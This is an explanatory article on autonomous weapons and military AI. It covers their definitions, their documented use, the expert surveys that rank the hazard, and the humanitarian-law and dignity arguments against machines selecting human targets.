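# Autonomous weapons and military AI as a top-ranked hazard for rights advocates, security scholars and catastrophic-risk researchers

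## What autonomous weapons and military AI are, and who fears them

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets from sensor data without anyone choosing the particular target. Campaigners call such weapons killer robots. Military AI is a broader term that also covers software that fires nothing, such as programs that suggest targets to officers or help commanders follow a battle. Armed forces have fielded simple autonomous weapons for decades, mostly against missiles and radars. Cheap drones and machine learning now make it practical to build weapons that pick out vehicles and people. Since 2017, governments have discussed autonomous weapons in an expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms.

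Human-rights and humanitarian organisations, scholars of security and arms control, and researchers of catastrophic risk disagree about much in AI, but observers often say they all rank autonomous weapons and military AI among its top hazards. It is unclear how deep this agreement goes, partly because people who talk about military AI do not always mean the same machines.

### A definition by function

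The most widely repeated definition of an autonomous weapon comes from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines these weapons by what happens after a person switches them on. Sensors measure something in the surroundings, such as heat, shape, speed, weight or a radar signal. The weapon compares the reading with a "target profile", for instance the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle, and strikes if they match. The user knows roughly what kind of thing the weapon will hit, but not which one, or exactly when and where.

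A remotely piloted drone falls outside this definition as long as a pilot watches the video, picks the target and orders the shot, even if the drone navigates by itself. The definition covers only autonomy in selecting a target and applying force to it.

The definition also covers crude devices such as landmines. A landmine's sensor is a pressure plate, its target profile is a certain weight, and the soldier who buries it cannot know who will step on it. The ICRC calls mines "unsophisticated" autonomous weapons and stresses that an autonomous weapon need not contain any AI. Air-defence systems with autonomous modes generally run on simple fixed rules. Machine learning matters because it widens the range of things a weapon can try to recognise and can make the weapon's behaviour harder to predict.

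The Pentagon's definition is close to the ICRC's. Its January 2023 directive, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), covers any weapon that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, and expressly includes weapons that an operator can override. France has used a much narrower definition, a weapon that can change its own rules of operation, under which hardly any autonomous weapons exist yet. Officials who disagree about whether these weapons are hypothetical or routine may therefore be describing the same arsenal correctly under different definitions.

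The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts spent much of its time on this problem. On 4 September 2026 its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, put on record how the group understood its own working characterisation. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, he told delegates that the test is what a system "is capable of", not what it was designed to do. He also distinguished between two ways of giving a weapon its orders. If the people planning an attack have themselves identified a particular formation, such as a specific tank column, they have chosen the targets. If they specify only a class of object, such as tanks, and leave the system to determine which ones to strike, the system stays within the characterisation. Because the test is capability, a drone with both a manual and an autonomous mode would seem to count even when its crew flies it by hand.

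Anti-personnel autonomous weapons are an important subclass, designed or used to target people rather than objects such as vehicles or missiles.

### Decision support and command

A decision-support system recommends targets or courses of action to a person who formally decides. The best-known example is the software Israeli forces have used to suggest targets in Gaza. The software doesn't release bombs, and an officer has to approve each strike, so the ICRC leaves such tools out of its analysis of autonomous weapons. They still raise some of the same worries about how much thought the officer gives to the suggestion.

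Command and control is a broader term still, covering the people, procedures and systems by which commanders learn what is happening and direct their forces. Nuclear command and control is the part that handles warning, communication and decisions for nuclear weapons. At a missile-warning centre, for example, software combines heat detected by satellites with radar tracks to estimate whether an attack is under way. AI that improved or replaced this software would not select targets or fire weapons, but its output would go to people with the authority to order a nuclear launch.

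These categories can overlap. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December 2025 draft by the CCW's experts, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components. A targeting program that passes coordinates to an officer is decision support. If an army removed the officer and connected the same program to a launcher, the program and launcher together would be an autonomous weapon, though neither is one alone. The distinctions still matter because a treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover targeting software or nuclear warning systems.

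### Human control and the law

Specialists describe a person's role in an attack as being in, on or out of the loop. A person *in* the loop must approve each attack. A person *on* the loop watches the weapon operate by itself and can stop it. A person *out of* the loop has no part in the attack after the weapon is activated. The Just Security article *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* roughly equates human-in-the-loop weapons with the Pentagon's "semi-autonomous" class and human-on-the-loop weapons with its "operator-supervised" class.

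The loop terms describe where a person sits in the process but indicate little about what that person understands. Meaningful human control is a disputed standard meant to fill that gap. It requires a person to understand, direct and answer for a use of force. Someone who approves strikes faster than they can read the screen is in the loop, but few would call their control meaningful. Rival phrases include "effective human control" and "appropriate human judgment". According to Just Security, some of these phrases describe technical capacity and others military policy, but people often use them interchangeably.

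International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to autonomous weapons as it does to any others. Three of its duties come up constantly:

- *Distinction* requires the parties to a conflict to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. It protects civilians unless and for as long as they take a direct part in hostilities, and it protects fighters who are wounded, sick or surrendering.
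- *Proportionality* forbids an attack when the civilian harm to expect from it would be excessive in relation to the military advantage.
- *Precautions* oblige those who plan or carry out an attack to do what is feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, and to call the attack off if the target turns out to be the wrong one.

When an autonomous weapon can circle for hours and strike several times, lawyers disagree about whether it carries out one attack or several, and whether an attack begins at launch or when the weapon finds a target. The ICRC holds that each selection and strike is a separate attack, which begins when a person activates the weapon, because that is the last point at which a person can make the legal assessment. On that view, a commander would have to judge beforehand every strike the weapon might make, across the whole area and period of its operation.

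### The record of use

The least controversial autonomous weapons are those used for missile defence. Warships carry close-in weapon systems, fast-firing guns that track and shoot at incoming missiles, and some armoured vehicles carry "active protection systems" that do the same against rockets. The missiles arrive too quickly for a person to approve each shot. The ICRC says militaries typically use autonomous weapons only against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, and mostly where civilians are absent or kept out by barriers. Many of the weapons are stationary, and an operator supervises almost all of them in real time and can intervene. Mines are the exception, and states have dealt with them through separate treaties.

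Loitering munitions loosen some of these constraints. Such a weapon flies to an area, waits there, and dives on a target when one appears. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the 1980s, can circle for up to nine hours searching for the emissions of air-defence radars. Its manufacturer has called it an autonomous weapon, but not everyone does. In an article from *The Verge* reprinted in Petra Rešlová's case study *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Jack McDonald, of the war studies department at King's College London, describes a long-running and unsettled dispute over how to label loitering munitions. Many have an operator who chooses the target over a video link.

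In March 2021 a UN panel of experts published a 548-page report on the civil war in Libya. One paragraph described the rout of forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar near Tripoli a year earlier. The panel wrote that unmanned combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down and attacked convoys and retreating troops. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive charge. The panel added that operators had programmed the autonomous systems to attack without a data connection. News outlets around the world covered the paragraph, with headlines saying that a robot had killed people on its own for the first time.

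The text supports a weaker claim, because the panel's "or" leaves unclear which weapon hit whom. Hitoshi Nasu, a professor of international law, wrote in the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) that the panel did not state with certainty that systems operating without human supervision had killed anyone. Nasu describes the drone as an anti-personnel weapon that can run autonomously or under manual control, so having an autonomous mode would not show that its operators used it that month. Howitzers and rocket launchers were also used in the offensive, which makes it even harder to attribute any death to a single weapon. Among the analysts in Rešlová's collection, Zachary Kallenborn thinks the report "heavily implies" the use of machine-learning targeting, while McDonald says only that the drone can be used autonomously and that we don't necessarily know whether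 it was.

The manufacturer, STM, has left the matter unclear. Its publicity said the drone had on-board machine learning for use against targets including persons, but after the panel's report the company denied that the drone could strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*.

The war in Ukraine has pushed development further, largely because of jamming. An attack drone that loses its radio link near the end of its flight usually misses, so manufacturers have added software that locks on to a target the pilot has already marked and steers the drone in without a link. This is autonomy in one sense, but a person chose the target, and the ICRC says that "locking on" to a pre-defined target does not of itself make a weapon autonomous. The US Department of Defense anticipated the loss of a link in an earlier version of its directive,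 which required that semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms not select new targets when communications fail. It therefore matters whether a drone's software makes it give up or look for another target when it loses the marked one.

Some claims go well beyond locking on to a target. In June 2026 a senior figure in Ukraine's defence industry told *New Scientist* that two years earlier ten drones with no human oversight had killed a couple of Russian soldiers. Later that year, a fully autonomous Russian weapon was alleged to have killed three people in Ukraine. Nobody has publicly proved either claim, but both are plausible given what the technology can now do.

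The public evidence may not improve much soon. Kallenborn remarked that a Kargu-2 on autopilot looks exactly like one under manual control, because the difference is in the programming, and this is true of the whole class of weapons. Footage can show a strike, and wreckage may contain a processor capable of recognising targets, but neither shows whether an operator confirmed the target or whether the link was working at the time. The operator's records might, but armies seldom publish them. The Turkish broadcaster A News made a milder version of this point in a November 2026 explainer, which noted that public information does not always establish how far humans took part in an individual attack. Even proof that someone approved a strike would not show how long that person spent looking at it.

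### The three groups

The first group consists of human-rights and humanitarian organisations, including Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of civil-society organisations. On 12 November 2026, the three jointly appealed for a treaty in Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). The ICRC usually appears alongside them, though it relies more on the law of armed conflict than on human-rights law and keeps a more diplomatic tone. People in this group tend to focus on the person a weapon targets, asking whether the weapon could detect a surrender and who would be responsible for an unlawful killing.

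Arms-control and security scholars work at research institutes, universities and defence think tanks. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) regularly take part in the Geneva talks. The programme for the 2026 sessions, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), gives a fair sample of their interests. SIPRI presented a study of how states are adapting military procurement to acquire AI faster, and UNIDIR took delegates through realistic scenarios of autonomous weapons on land, at sea and in the air. These scholars ask how states will behave once they own such weapons and know their rivals do too, and which limits anybody could verify.

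Catastrophic-risk researchers study events that could kill millions of people or permanently damage civilisation. They are the newest of the three groups and the most closely tied to the AI field. The group includes the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety, both American non-profits, and the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. These researchers focus on the worst case, asking how many people a weapon could kill if nothing stopped it, who might use it to take power, and whether humans could regain control after losing it.

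The boundaries between rights advocates, security scholars and catastrophic-risk researchers are loose. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, is known both for his work on keeping control of advanced AI and for his opposition to autonomous weapons. UNIDIR, a security institute, previewed a field manual on humanitarian law in March 2026. The ICRC lists escalation, a classic concern of security scholars, among its reasons for alarm. In the joint appeal of November 2026, Verity Coyle, a Human Rights Watch director, spoke of the "existential dangers" of autonomous weapons, a phrase one might sooner expect from a catastrophic-risk researcher.

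## How high experts rank the hazard in surveys

Surveys are the most direct way to check whether different kinds of experts place autonomous weapons and military AI near the top of AI's hazards. None of the surveys described here compared the answers of rights advocates, security scholars and catastrophic-risk researchers to the same question. Most covered one profession or combined the answers of several, and few covered autonomous weapons separately from other dangerous uses of AI.

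"Ranked high" can also mean several things. People may expect a hazard to do great harm, think it likely to end in catastrophe, name it among their chief worries, or want it banned outright. These views needn't go together. Someone might believe that no machine should ever choose whom to kill and still expect malware to do far more damage over the next five years.

### The Delphi study of 272 experts

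*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports how 272 experts from 37 countries compared 24 kinds of AI risk. A team centred on the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland surveyed them using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, see one another's reasons and may revise their answers. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all of them.

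Panellists needed at least two years in a relevant job, for instance at an AI laboratory, a policy institute or a government AI agency, or at least three substantial contributions to research on AI risk and governance. The team found them through a contact list, professional networks, colleagues' recommendations and a public self-nomination form. It could track response rates only for the contact list and the recommendations, where 163 of the 826 people invited (20%) took part.

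Panellists rated only the risks in which they claimed expertise. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. A panellist might put 20 points on catastrophic harm, 40 on severe harm and 40 on substantial harm. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or the global collapse of something less tangible, such as democracy or privacy. Panellists rated each risk under two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and companies add no new safeguards specific to AI. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

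Five categories had the highest mean severity under business as usual:

| Risk category | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Mean chance of catastrophe by 2030 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) |
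| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) |

Autonomous weapons fall under "weapons and cyberattacks". That category ties with two others on mean severity, and fifth place is only 0.05 points behind, so the order within the top five means very little. The intervals for the chance of catastrophe also overlap. With pragmatic mitigations, the panel's estimate of that chance for weapons and cyberattacks fell by nine percentage points to about 12%, still one of the five risks above 10%.

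The panel put the chance of catastrophe within five years at 21%, but its estimates were high for nearly every risk. It gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance under business as usual, and none fell below 5% even with mitigations. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge several reasons to suspect that such figures are too high. The panellists specialise in AI risk and have no record as forecasters, people who volunteer for such a survey may worry more than their peers, and earlier research found that subject experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

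These biases could have changed the ranking by inflating some figures more than others, because a different group of people judged each risk. Eighty-four people claimed expertise in weapons and cyberattacks, 34 in environmental harm and 163 in lack of transparency. If specialists tend to be most alarmed about their own subject, and some subjects attract more alarmed people than others, part of the ranking reflects differences between the groups.

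A separate question avoids this problem because the whole panel saw all 24 risks. Each person was asked to pick up to three that concerned them most for the next five years. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), followed by power centralisation (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), dangerous capabilities (21.6%) and loss of consensus reality (21.6%).

If every panellist had picked three of the 24 risks at random, each risk would have drawn 12.5% of the panel, or less if some picked fewer than three. Weapons and cyberattacks stood out at 26.8%, a bit more than twice that level. But nearly three-quarters of the panel did not pick that risk, and it led power centralisation by nine people at most. Saeri and colleagues describe the result as "dispersion rather than consensus".

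The best reason to take the category's high rank seriously is that it came near the top on both measures. Overreliance on AI, by contrast, came eighth among the panel's top concerns but twentieth by severity.

### What the Delphi category contains

The panel rated autonomous weapons only as part of a broader category, which covered using AI to develop cyber weapons, develop new weapons or enhance existing ones, or use weapons to cause mass harm. Lethal autonomous weapons are one example in the description, alongside chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and high-yield explosives. A panellist who feared a home-made pathogen would therefore have rated the same category as one who feared swarms of armed drones. Saeri and colleagues list this breadth among the study's limitations, noting that the category runs from states' autonomous weapons programmes to individuals misusing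 off-the-shelf tools. They accepted it because a longer list of risks would have exhausted the panel.

The 21% applies to a category that covers several dangers, and such a category is at least as likely to produce a catastrophe as any one of them. If the panellists reasoned consistently, the figure they had in mind for autonomous weapons alone was at most 21%, and it could have been much lower.

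The panellists' written comments suggest that many were thinking of cyberattacks. The paper's supplement prints five comments on this category, which the team chose partly because they reflected patterns across several experts. Four are about cyberattacks, and the fifth is about who should be responsible for security and mentions autonomy, robotics and biology in passing. None is about autonomous weapons. One comment mentions the ICRC, but as the victim of a 2022 data breach that exposed the records of more than 515,000 people. Nothing in the comments suggests that concern about autonomous weapons drove the rating, though five comments are a small sample and people may write most about what they know best.

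The definition of catastrophe includes $100 billion in losses, so a wave of cybercrime could qualify without killing anybody. One commenter makes this argument, claiming that cyberattacks involving AI already cost far more than $20 billion a year, which adds up to more than $100 billion over five years. Saeri and colleagues warn that some panellists may have focused on financial harm because it was easier to quantify.

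The scale also fits some objections to autonomous weapons better than others. It rates the physical harm from an incident that kills 1 to 99 people as "substantial", the middle of five levels. If the UN panel had proved that an autonomous drone killed retreating soldiers in Libya in 2020, that incident would probably have received the same rating. The scale has a separate column for human and civil rights, but its upper levels depend on how many thousands or millions of people a violation affects. An advocate who thinks it wrong for a machine to choose even one victim has no obvious way to express that view on the scale, so a score for autonomous weapons, whether high or low, would not have settled the human-rights case.

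Some worries about military AI probably ended up in other categories. "Competitive dynamics" includes states racing to deploy AI for strategic advantage. "Overreliance and unsafe use" could cover an officer who trusts targeting software too much. One panellist mentioned bias in "killchain decisions" (the steps by which armed forces find and strike a target) in a comment about unfair discrimination. No category covered decision support in armed forces or nuclear command and control. The Delphi study may therefore overstate concern about autonomous weapons, because it counts malware and pathogens with them, and understate concern about military AI more broadly, because it spreads that concern across several categories.

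Panellists rated national security among the sectors most vulnerable to AI's risks. They were judging how badly each sector could suffer, and the team defined this one essentially as the armed forces, so a high rating meant that AI could harm the military, for example through a cyberattack. The ratings did not cover any danger that the military's own AI might pose to others.

It is also unclear whom the panel represents. Of the members who gave an employer, 45% worked at universities and 5% in government. Of those who gave a region, 79% were in North America or Europe. The paper has 188 named authors, many of whom sat on the panel. Their listed affiliations include RAND and the Center for a New American Security, two American institutes that study defence, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies catastrophic risk from AI. Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and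 SIPRI are not listed. The supplement does not break down the ratings by discipline, so readers cannot tell from the published results whether lawyers, security analysts and computer scientists ranked weapons alike. The team has posted its data online, so someone may be able to check.

### National-security practitioners in the United States

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, asked a narrower group much more specific questions. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 people based in the United States between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of these, 87% had worked for the US government. Those with government service had a median of ten years, and 47% of them had served in the defence department. Most respondents are practitioners, with some academics and technical experts, so they only roughly represent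 the arms-control and security scholars who follow the Geneva talks.

IST invited 350 people through its professional networks and respondents' suggestions, and offered $150 to those who finished. The respondents are not a random sample of the American security establishment, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues say the sample probably includes too many people who already care about AI policy. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against autonomous weapons, supported the survey and was a partner in it. IST says its supporters do not determine its conclusions. Tkeshelashvili is also a named author of the Delphi paper.

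When IST asked for the three greatest threats that AI posed to US national security, 72% of respondents included misuse by adversaries, an option that listed AI-enabled biological and cyber weapons as examples. Automated disinformation came next at 51%, while security flaws in AI systems and humans gradually ceding agency to AI drew 39% each. On this broad question, respondents' main worry about weapons seems to have been what an enemy could make with AI.

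On a later question about military AI alone, 62% of respondents said one of their top three concerns was that AI would speed up operations beyond the capacity of human command and control. Fully autonomous lethal systems that act without human authorisation had the second-highest average score, based on three points for a first-place ranking, two for a second and one for a third. The fear that adversaries' AI would erode American technological superiority came third. Respondents also worried about enemy swarms overwhelming US defences and about system failures causing unintended escalation.

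Unlike the Delphi study, this survey gives critics of military AI a list on which lethal autonomy is a separate item and ranks high. But respondents compared it only with other military concerns, so even the top concern could rank below biological weapons or disinformation on a broader list. The top concern was also about command rather than any particular weapon, so a treaty on autonomous weapons might not address it.

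The same people were keen on many military uses of AI. Only 2% saw no significant opportunity for it to make US forces more effective, while 73% named cyber defence as one of the main opportunities and 61% named intelligence analysis. In written answers about what held adoption back, they complained of untrained staff, data that different systems could not share, and slow procurement. Several wanted commanders to experiment more and tolerate some failures. IST also asked respondents to divide 100 points among six areas of technology that could be combined with AI, and autonomous weapons averaged within two points of an even share. This may be weak evidence of enthusiasm, since most people spread their points around, but it is odd for a group that ranks lethal autonomy as its second-greatest military concern. Perhaps many respondents want such weapons so long as a person authorises each attack,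 or want them because rivals will have them.

### What the practitioners would forbid

IST also asked which "red lines", or firm prohibitions, respondents would propose in order to prevent escalation or large-scale harm. The results differ sharply between nuclear and conventional weapons:

| Proposed red line | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons | 96% |
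| AI must not autonomously control nuclear command and control | 89% |
| AI must not start military actions that could trigger escalation between states | 70% |
| No autonomous cyber operations | 67% |
| No autonomous escalation of military operations | 65% |
| No lethal autonomy without human authorisation | 56% |
| No AI in mass surveillance | 52% |

Respondents chose the red lines they would propose, so the 56% does not show that the community is split almost evenly over autonomous weapons. Those who left out a red line did not necessarily oppose it, and some may have thought it impossible to enforce or less urgent than the others. The question's stated purpose of preventing escalation or large-scale harm also favours red lines on nuclear weapons. A respondent who objects to autonomous weapons because of what they do to individual victims might reasonably not have chosen that red line.

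Even so, the 40-point gap between nuclear use and lethal autonomy is too large to dismiss. Almost all of these practitioners want to keep AI out of the decision to launch nuclear weapons, but only a modest majority would propose prohibiting weapons that kill without human authorisation, which is the prohibition closest to what the campaigners want. The survey therefore strongly supports the claim that experts agree about nuclear command, at least among Americans, but gives much weaker support to the claim that they agree about autonomous weapons.

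Sixty-one per cent of respondents thought the United States should pursue arms-control agreements on AI-enabled weapons and 10% were against, with most of the others uncertain or attaching conditions. Among diplomatic and geopolitical risks, respondents worried most about the lack of international norms for military AI, which more than a third called extremely concerning. Fifty-four per cent expected AI to increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China, 7% expected it to reduce that risk, and 27% were unsure.

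Forty-two people, mostly specialists in defence or weapons of mass destruction, answered an optional part of the survey that covered nuclear weapons in more detail. Half were concerned about integrating current and near-term AI into nuclear command and control, including 29% who thought the risks clearly outweighed the benefits. Another 29% were neutral or had mixed feelings, and 21% were positive. Among their top three risks, 62% listed erroneous or ambiguous AI recommendations, 62% listed automation bias under time pressure, and 52% listed limited transparency. With only 42 respondents, one different answer would change a figure by more than two percentage points.

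In their written answers, respondents feared an accidental nuclear war far more than a deliberate one that AI made possible. Some might trust software whose reasoning a person can trace, but several would not trust generative models in a crisis. Some worried that weaker nuclear states might delegate launch authority to a machine because they could not survive a first strike. Respondents also saw a benefit in AI, chiefly for verifying that states were keeping to arms-control agreements.

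### What AI researchers mention unprompted

IST and the Delphi team both gave people a list to choose from. A University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, conducted in 2024 and published in 2026, also let respondents describe their worries in their own words. When the team sorted these answers, weapons did not form a separate category. "Geopolitics", which seems the closest category, accounted for 0.2%.

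This result is the strongest evidence against the claim that AI experts in general put weapons near the top. The survey was much larger than the others, and its question did not mention autonomous weapons. Several things could explain the result even if respondents were worried about weapons. Some may have written "misuse" or "bad actors", which would be counted in a broader category. Most AI researchers work outside defence, and people asked for a worry tend to mention what they meet in their own work or in the news. They can consider a hazard grave without it being the first one they think of. Still, if weapons were among the profession's chief fears, respondents would probably have mentioned them often enough to need a separate category.

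Earlier evidence shows how a group can feel strongly about autonomous weapons without raising the subject. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 524 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. They overwhelmingly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, but objected less to other military work, particularly logistics software. They were judging what members of their profession should refuse to build, and did not have to compare the hazard with others, such as disinformation. Both results may hold because most machine-learning researchers think these weapons are wrong, but very few spend much time worrying about them.

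There is less survey evidence about catastrophic-risk researchers, and what exists is old. In 2021 Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett published a survey of people who worked on existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. They asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused such a catastrophe and to estimate the probability that each of several scenarios was responsible. The scenarios included a war between humans that AI had made worse, AI systems seizing influence, and people deliberately misusing AI. Respondents disagreed a good deal about which scenarios were most likely.

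The inclusion of war shows that these researchers took military routes to catastrophe seriously well before the current generation of AI systems. They may have had dangers other than autonomous weapons in mind, since AI could also worsen a war by, for example, destabilizing nuclear deterrence. Respondents also made their estimates on the assumption that an AI catastrophe had occurred, so they could rate war as the most likely route even if they considered such a catastrophe very unlikely.

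### How the question changes the rank

Small changes in what a question covers can greatly change the answers. A public survey in nine countries in January 2026 found opposition to lethal autonomy but not to military AI in general. The machine-learning researchers in the 2021 study also viewed lethal uses differently from logistics. A newspaper could therefore report either that people reject military AI or that they accept it, depending on which question it picked. Surveys about "lethal autonomous weapons" also provide little evidence about attitudes to decision-support systems, which may influence many more attacks.

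Experts' answers also depend on the remedy proposed. Nearly all of IST's respondents agreed that humans should decide on nuclear use. Among the 42 people in the nuclear section, 62% supported using arms control to set red lines or prohibit specific uses of AI in nuclear systems, while 72% favoured confidence-building measures, which reassure rivals without necessarily banning anything. The two groups of respondents are not identical, so the figures don't measure how many people changed their answer. But someone can firmly believe that humans should decide and still doubt that a treaty is the way to ensure it, particularly if they think the other side would cheat.

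Thresholds have an even larger effect on estimates of catastrophe. The Delphi panel's 21% estimate was for an event that could involve either a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Saeri and colleagues point out that earlier forecasting tournaments used stricter definitions, in one case 800 million deaths, and produced probabilities between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. The definition can't account for the entire gap, because those forecasters were different people answering in different years about AI as a whole. Still, saying that experts see a one-in-five chance of catastrophe is uninformative without the definition.

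Labels make the problem worse when the results are summarized. The paper's short name for its category is "weapons & cyberattacks", but a heading on the team's own summary page, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, reduces it to "weaponization". A campaigner could quote that heading in good faith as proof that experts rank AI weapons among the three most severe risks, although much of the concern may have been about malware.

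The same opinions could have put autonomous weapons near the top of the Delphi list or well down it, depending on how the team divided the categories. Suppose the team had split the weapons category into four: cyber weapons, chemical and biological weapons, nuclear and radiological weapons, and lethal autonomous weapons. The list would then have had 27 items, and each would have drawn about 11% of the panel if people had made their three picks at random. If everyone who chose the original category had picked just one of its parts, and they had divided equally, each part would have drawn 6.7%, so the panel's top concern would have become four items of below-average concern. Lethal autonomous weapons would have reached the average only if about four in ten of those people had picked them. Some might have picked two of the parts, which would raise these figures, and nobody knows how the real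 choices would have fallen.

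## The human-rights and humanitarian case: dignity, law and accountability

Rights advocates start with what happens to a single person whom a machine selects for attack, and most of their argument would hold even if autonomous weapons never killed a million people.

Philosophers developed much of the case before governments took an interest. Robert Sparrow argued in a 2007 essay, "Killer Robots", that nobody could fairly be blamed when such a weapon committed a war crime. In 2012 Peter Asaro argued that people have a duty not to hand the decision to kill to a machine. That November Human Rights Watch (2012) published *Losing Humanity*, a 50-page report urging governments to ban fully autonomous weapons pre-emptively. Five months later Christof Heyns (2013), the United Nations' independent expert on unlawful killings, proposed milder measures in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial,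 summary or arbitrary executions*. He called for national moratoria and an international panel to study the question. He also set out the opposing view, including the claim that rejecting the technology altogether might fail to protect life.

States debated the UN expert's report in May 2013. *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'*, by the British campaign group Article 36, describes this as their first discussion of these weapons in an international forum. The fullest recent version of the case is *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human-rights clinic.

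### Dignity

The argument from dignity begins with the idea that every human being has a worth that nobody can take away. Someone who kills without taking that worth into account treats the victim as an object, and so wrongs the victim whatever else is true of the killing. Only a being that understands what a life is and what its loss means can take that worth into account, and a machine understands neither. So when a machine selects a person and fires, nobody has taken that person's worth into account.

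The dignity objection is about how people are killed, not how many die or whether they were the right people. Human Rights Watch says it would remain even if the weapons made no errors, which the organization thinks extremely unlikely. Asaro, whom it quotes, argues that people know what a life is worth because they have lost others and will die themselves. Heyns argued that a human being somewhere has to decide to use lethal force and bear the moral burden of each death.

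Critics also object that the weapon reduces people to data. Developers write or train the target profile long before an attack, when nobody's life is at stake. The weapon then strikes whoever matches it. Nobody considers the victim as an individual at either point, and the victim's death is interchangeable with that of anyone else in range.

Human Rights Watch adds that machines lack the compassion that makes many people reluctant to kill even when the law allows it. This is a different sort of claim because it implies that more people will die, and evidence could count against it. Soldiers also kill out of fear and anger, and Human Rights Watch accepts that machines would feel neither.

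The dignity argument faces a difficulty because ordinary warfare often fails the same test. An artillery crew shelling a trench at night knows nothing about the people in it and doesn't consider them individually. Someone also decides to use an autonomous weapon. The ICRC itself insists that a human always makes the decision to carry out the attack, however much its supporters talk about the machine "deciding". That person has arguably weighed the lives at stake as carefully as the artillery crew has.

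One answer may lie in Heyns's remark that delegating the decision rules out a moment of deliberation "in those cases where it may be feasible". The artillery crew might not stop to think, but it has chosen that trench at that time, and it could hold fire if it saw a white flag. With an autonomous weapon, nobody is in a position to hold fire for a particular person. This difference seems real, but it is one of degree and depends on how long the weapon operates and who is watching it. The argument also has little force against a ship's gun that shoots down missiles.

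### Judgement and the law of war

The legal argument is about whether a commander can fulfil the duties of distinction, proportionality and precautions without knowing whom or what the weapon will strike. It does not depend on any view about dignity.

Surrender is the clearest difficulty. The ICRC points out that no single gesture has an agreed legal meaning. Belgium and France treat a white flag as surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a request to talk. To a sensor, a soldier laying down a rifle to raise his hands may look much like one about to shoulder it. A wounded soldier might lie still, thrash in pain or crawl towards the enemy for help. Anyone in these situations can go from lawful target to protected person within seconds, long after the commander activated the weapon.

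Civilians raise the same problem. A man who steals guns from an army base to sell for his own profit remains a civilian and may not be attacked. If he is taking them to the other side, he is participating directly in hostilities and loses that protection. His movements could be identical in both cases, so a better camera would not show which one applies.

An old rule also prohibits denial of quarter, which means fighting on the basis that nobody will survive. The ICRC says an army may violate this rule, depending on the circumstances, if it releases large numbers of anti-personnel autonomous weapons that cannot recognise surrender or injury. Each weapon might strike people whom an earlier one had already disabled.

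Proportionality is hard to judge in advance because civilian harm and military advantage both depend on when and where the strike happens. Destroying a bridge gives a large advantage on the day an enemy column needs to cross it and perhaps none a week later. The civilian harm includes foreseeable indirect effects, such as a hospital losing power. A commander who activates an autonomous weapon for several hours over a city has to weigh harm against advantage for strikes whose time, place and target are unknown.

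Some states say that military advantage should be judged across an attack as a whole. The ICRC accepts this for strikes with a common purpose. An air force that sends loitering munitions against several radars to disable an air-defence system can consider the value of the whole operation. But it can't add up the value of unrelated strikes merely because one weapon carried them out.

Some objects are easier than people to identify as lawful targets. A tank is a military objective by its nature and remains one. A pickup truck that soldiers have borrowed is a military objective only while they use it, and to a sensor it looks like trucks carrying fleeing families. The ICRC therefore sees much less risk in a weapon that targets a type of submarine than in one that targets trucks.

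Advocates mix two claims here. The first is that machines can't make these judgements. *A Hazard to Human Rights* relies heavily on this claim, with phrases such as "it seems unlikely" and "at least at this point". These are forecasts about technology, and defenders of military autonomy answer that machines might one day obey the law better than soldiers do. The second claim is that the law places these duties on people, however well the machine performs. The ICRC relies more on this one. It notes that the treaty rules on precautions address "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and reasons that these people must be able to foresee what they are setting off.

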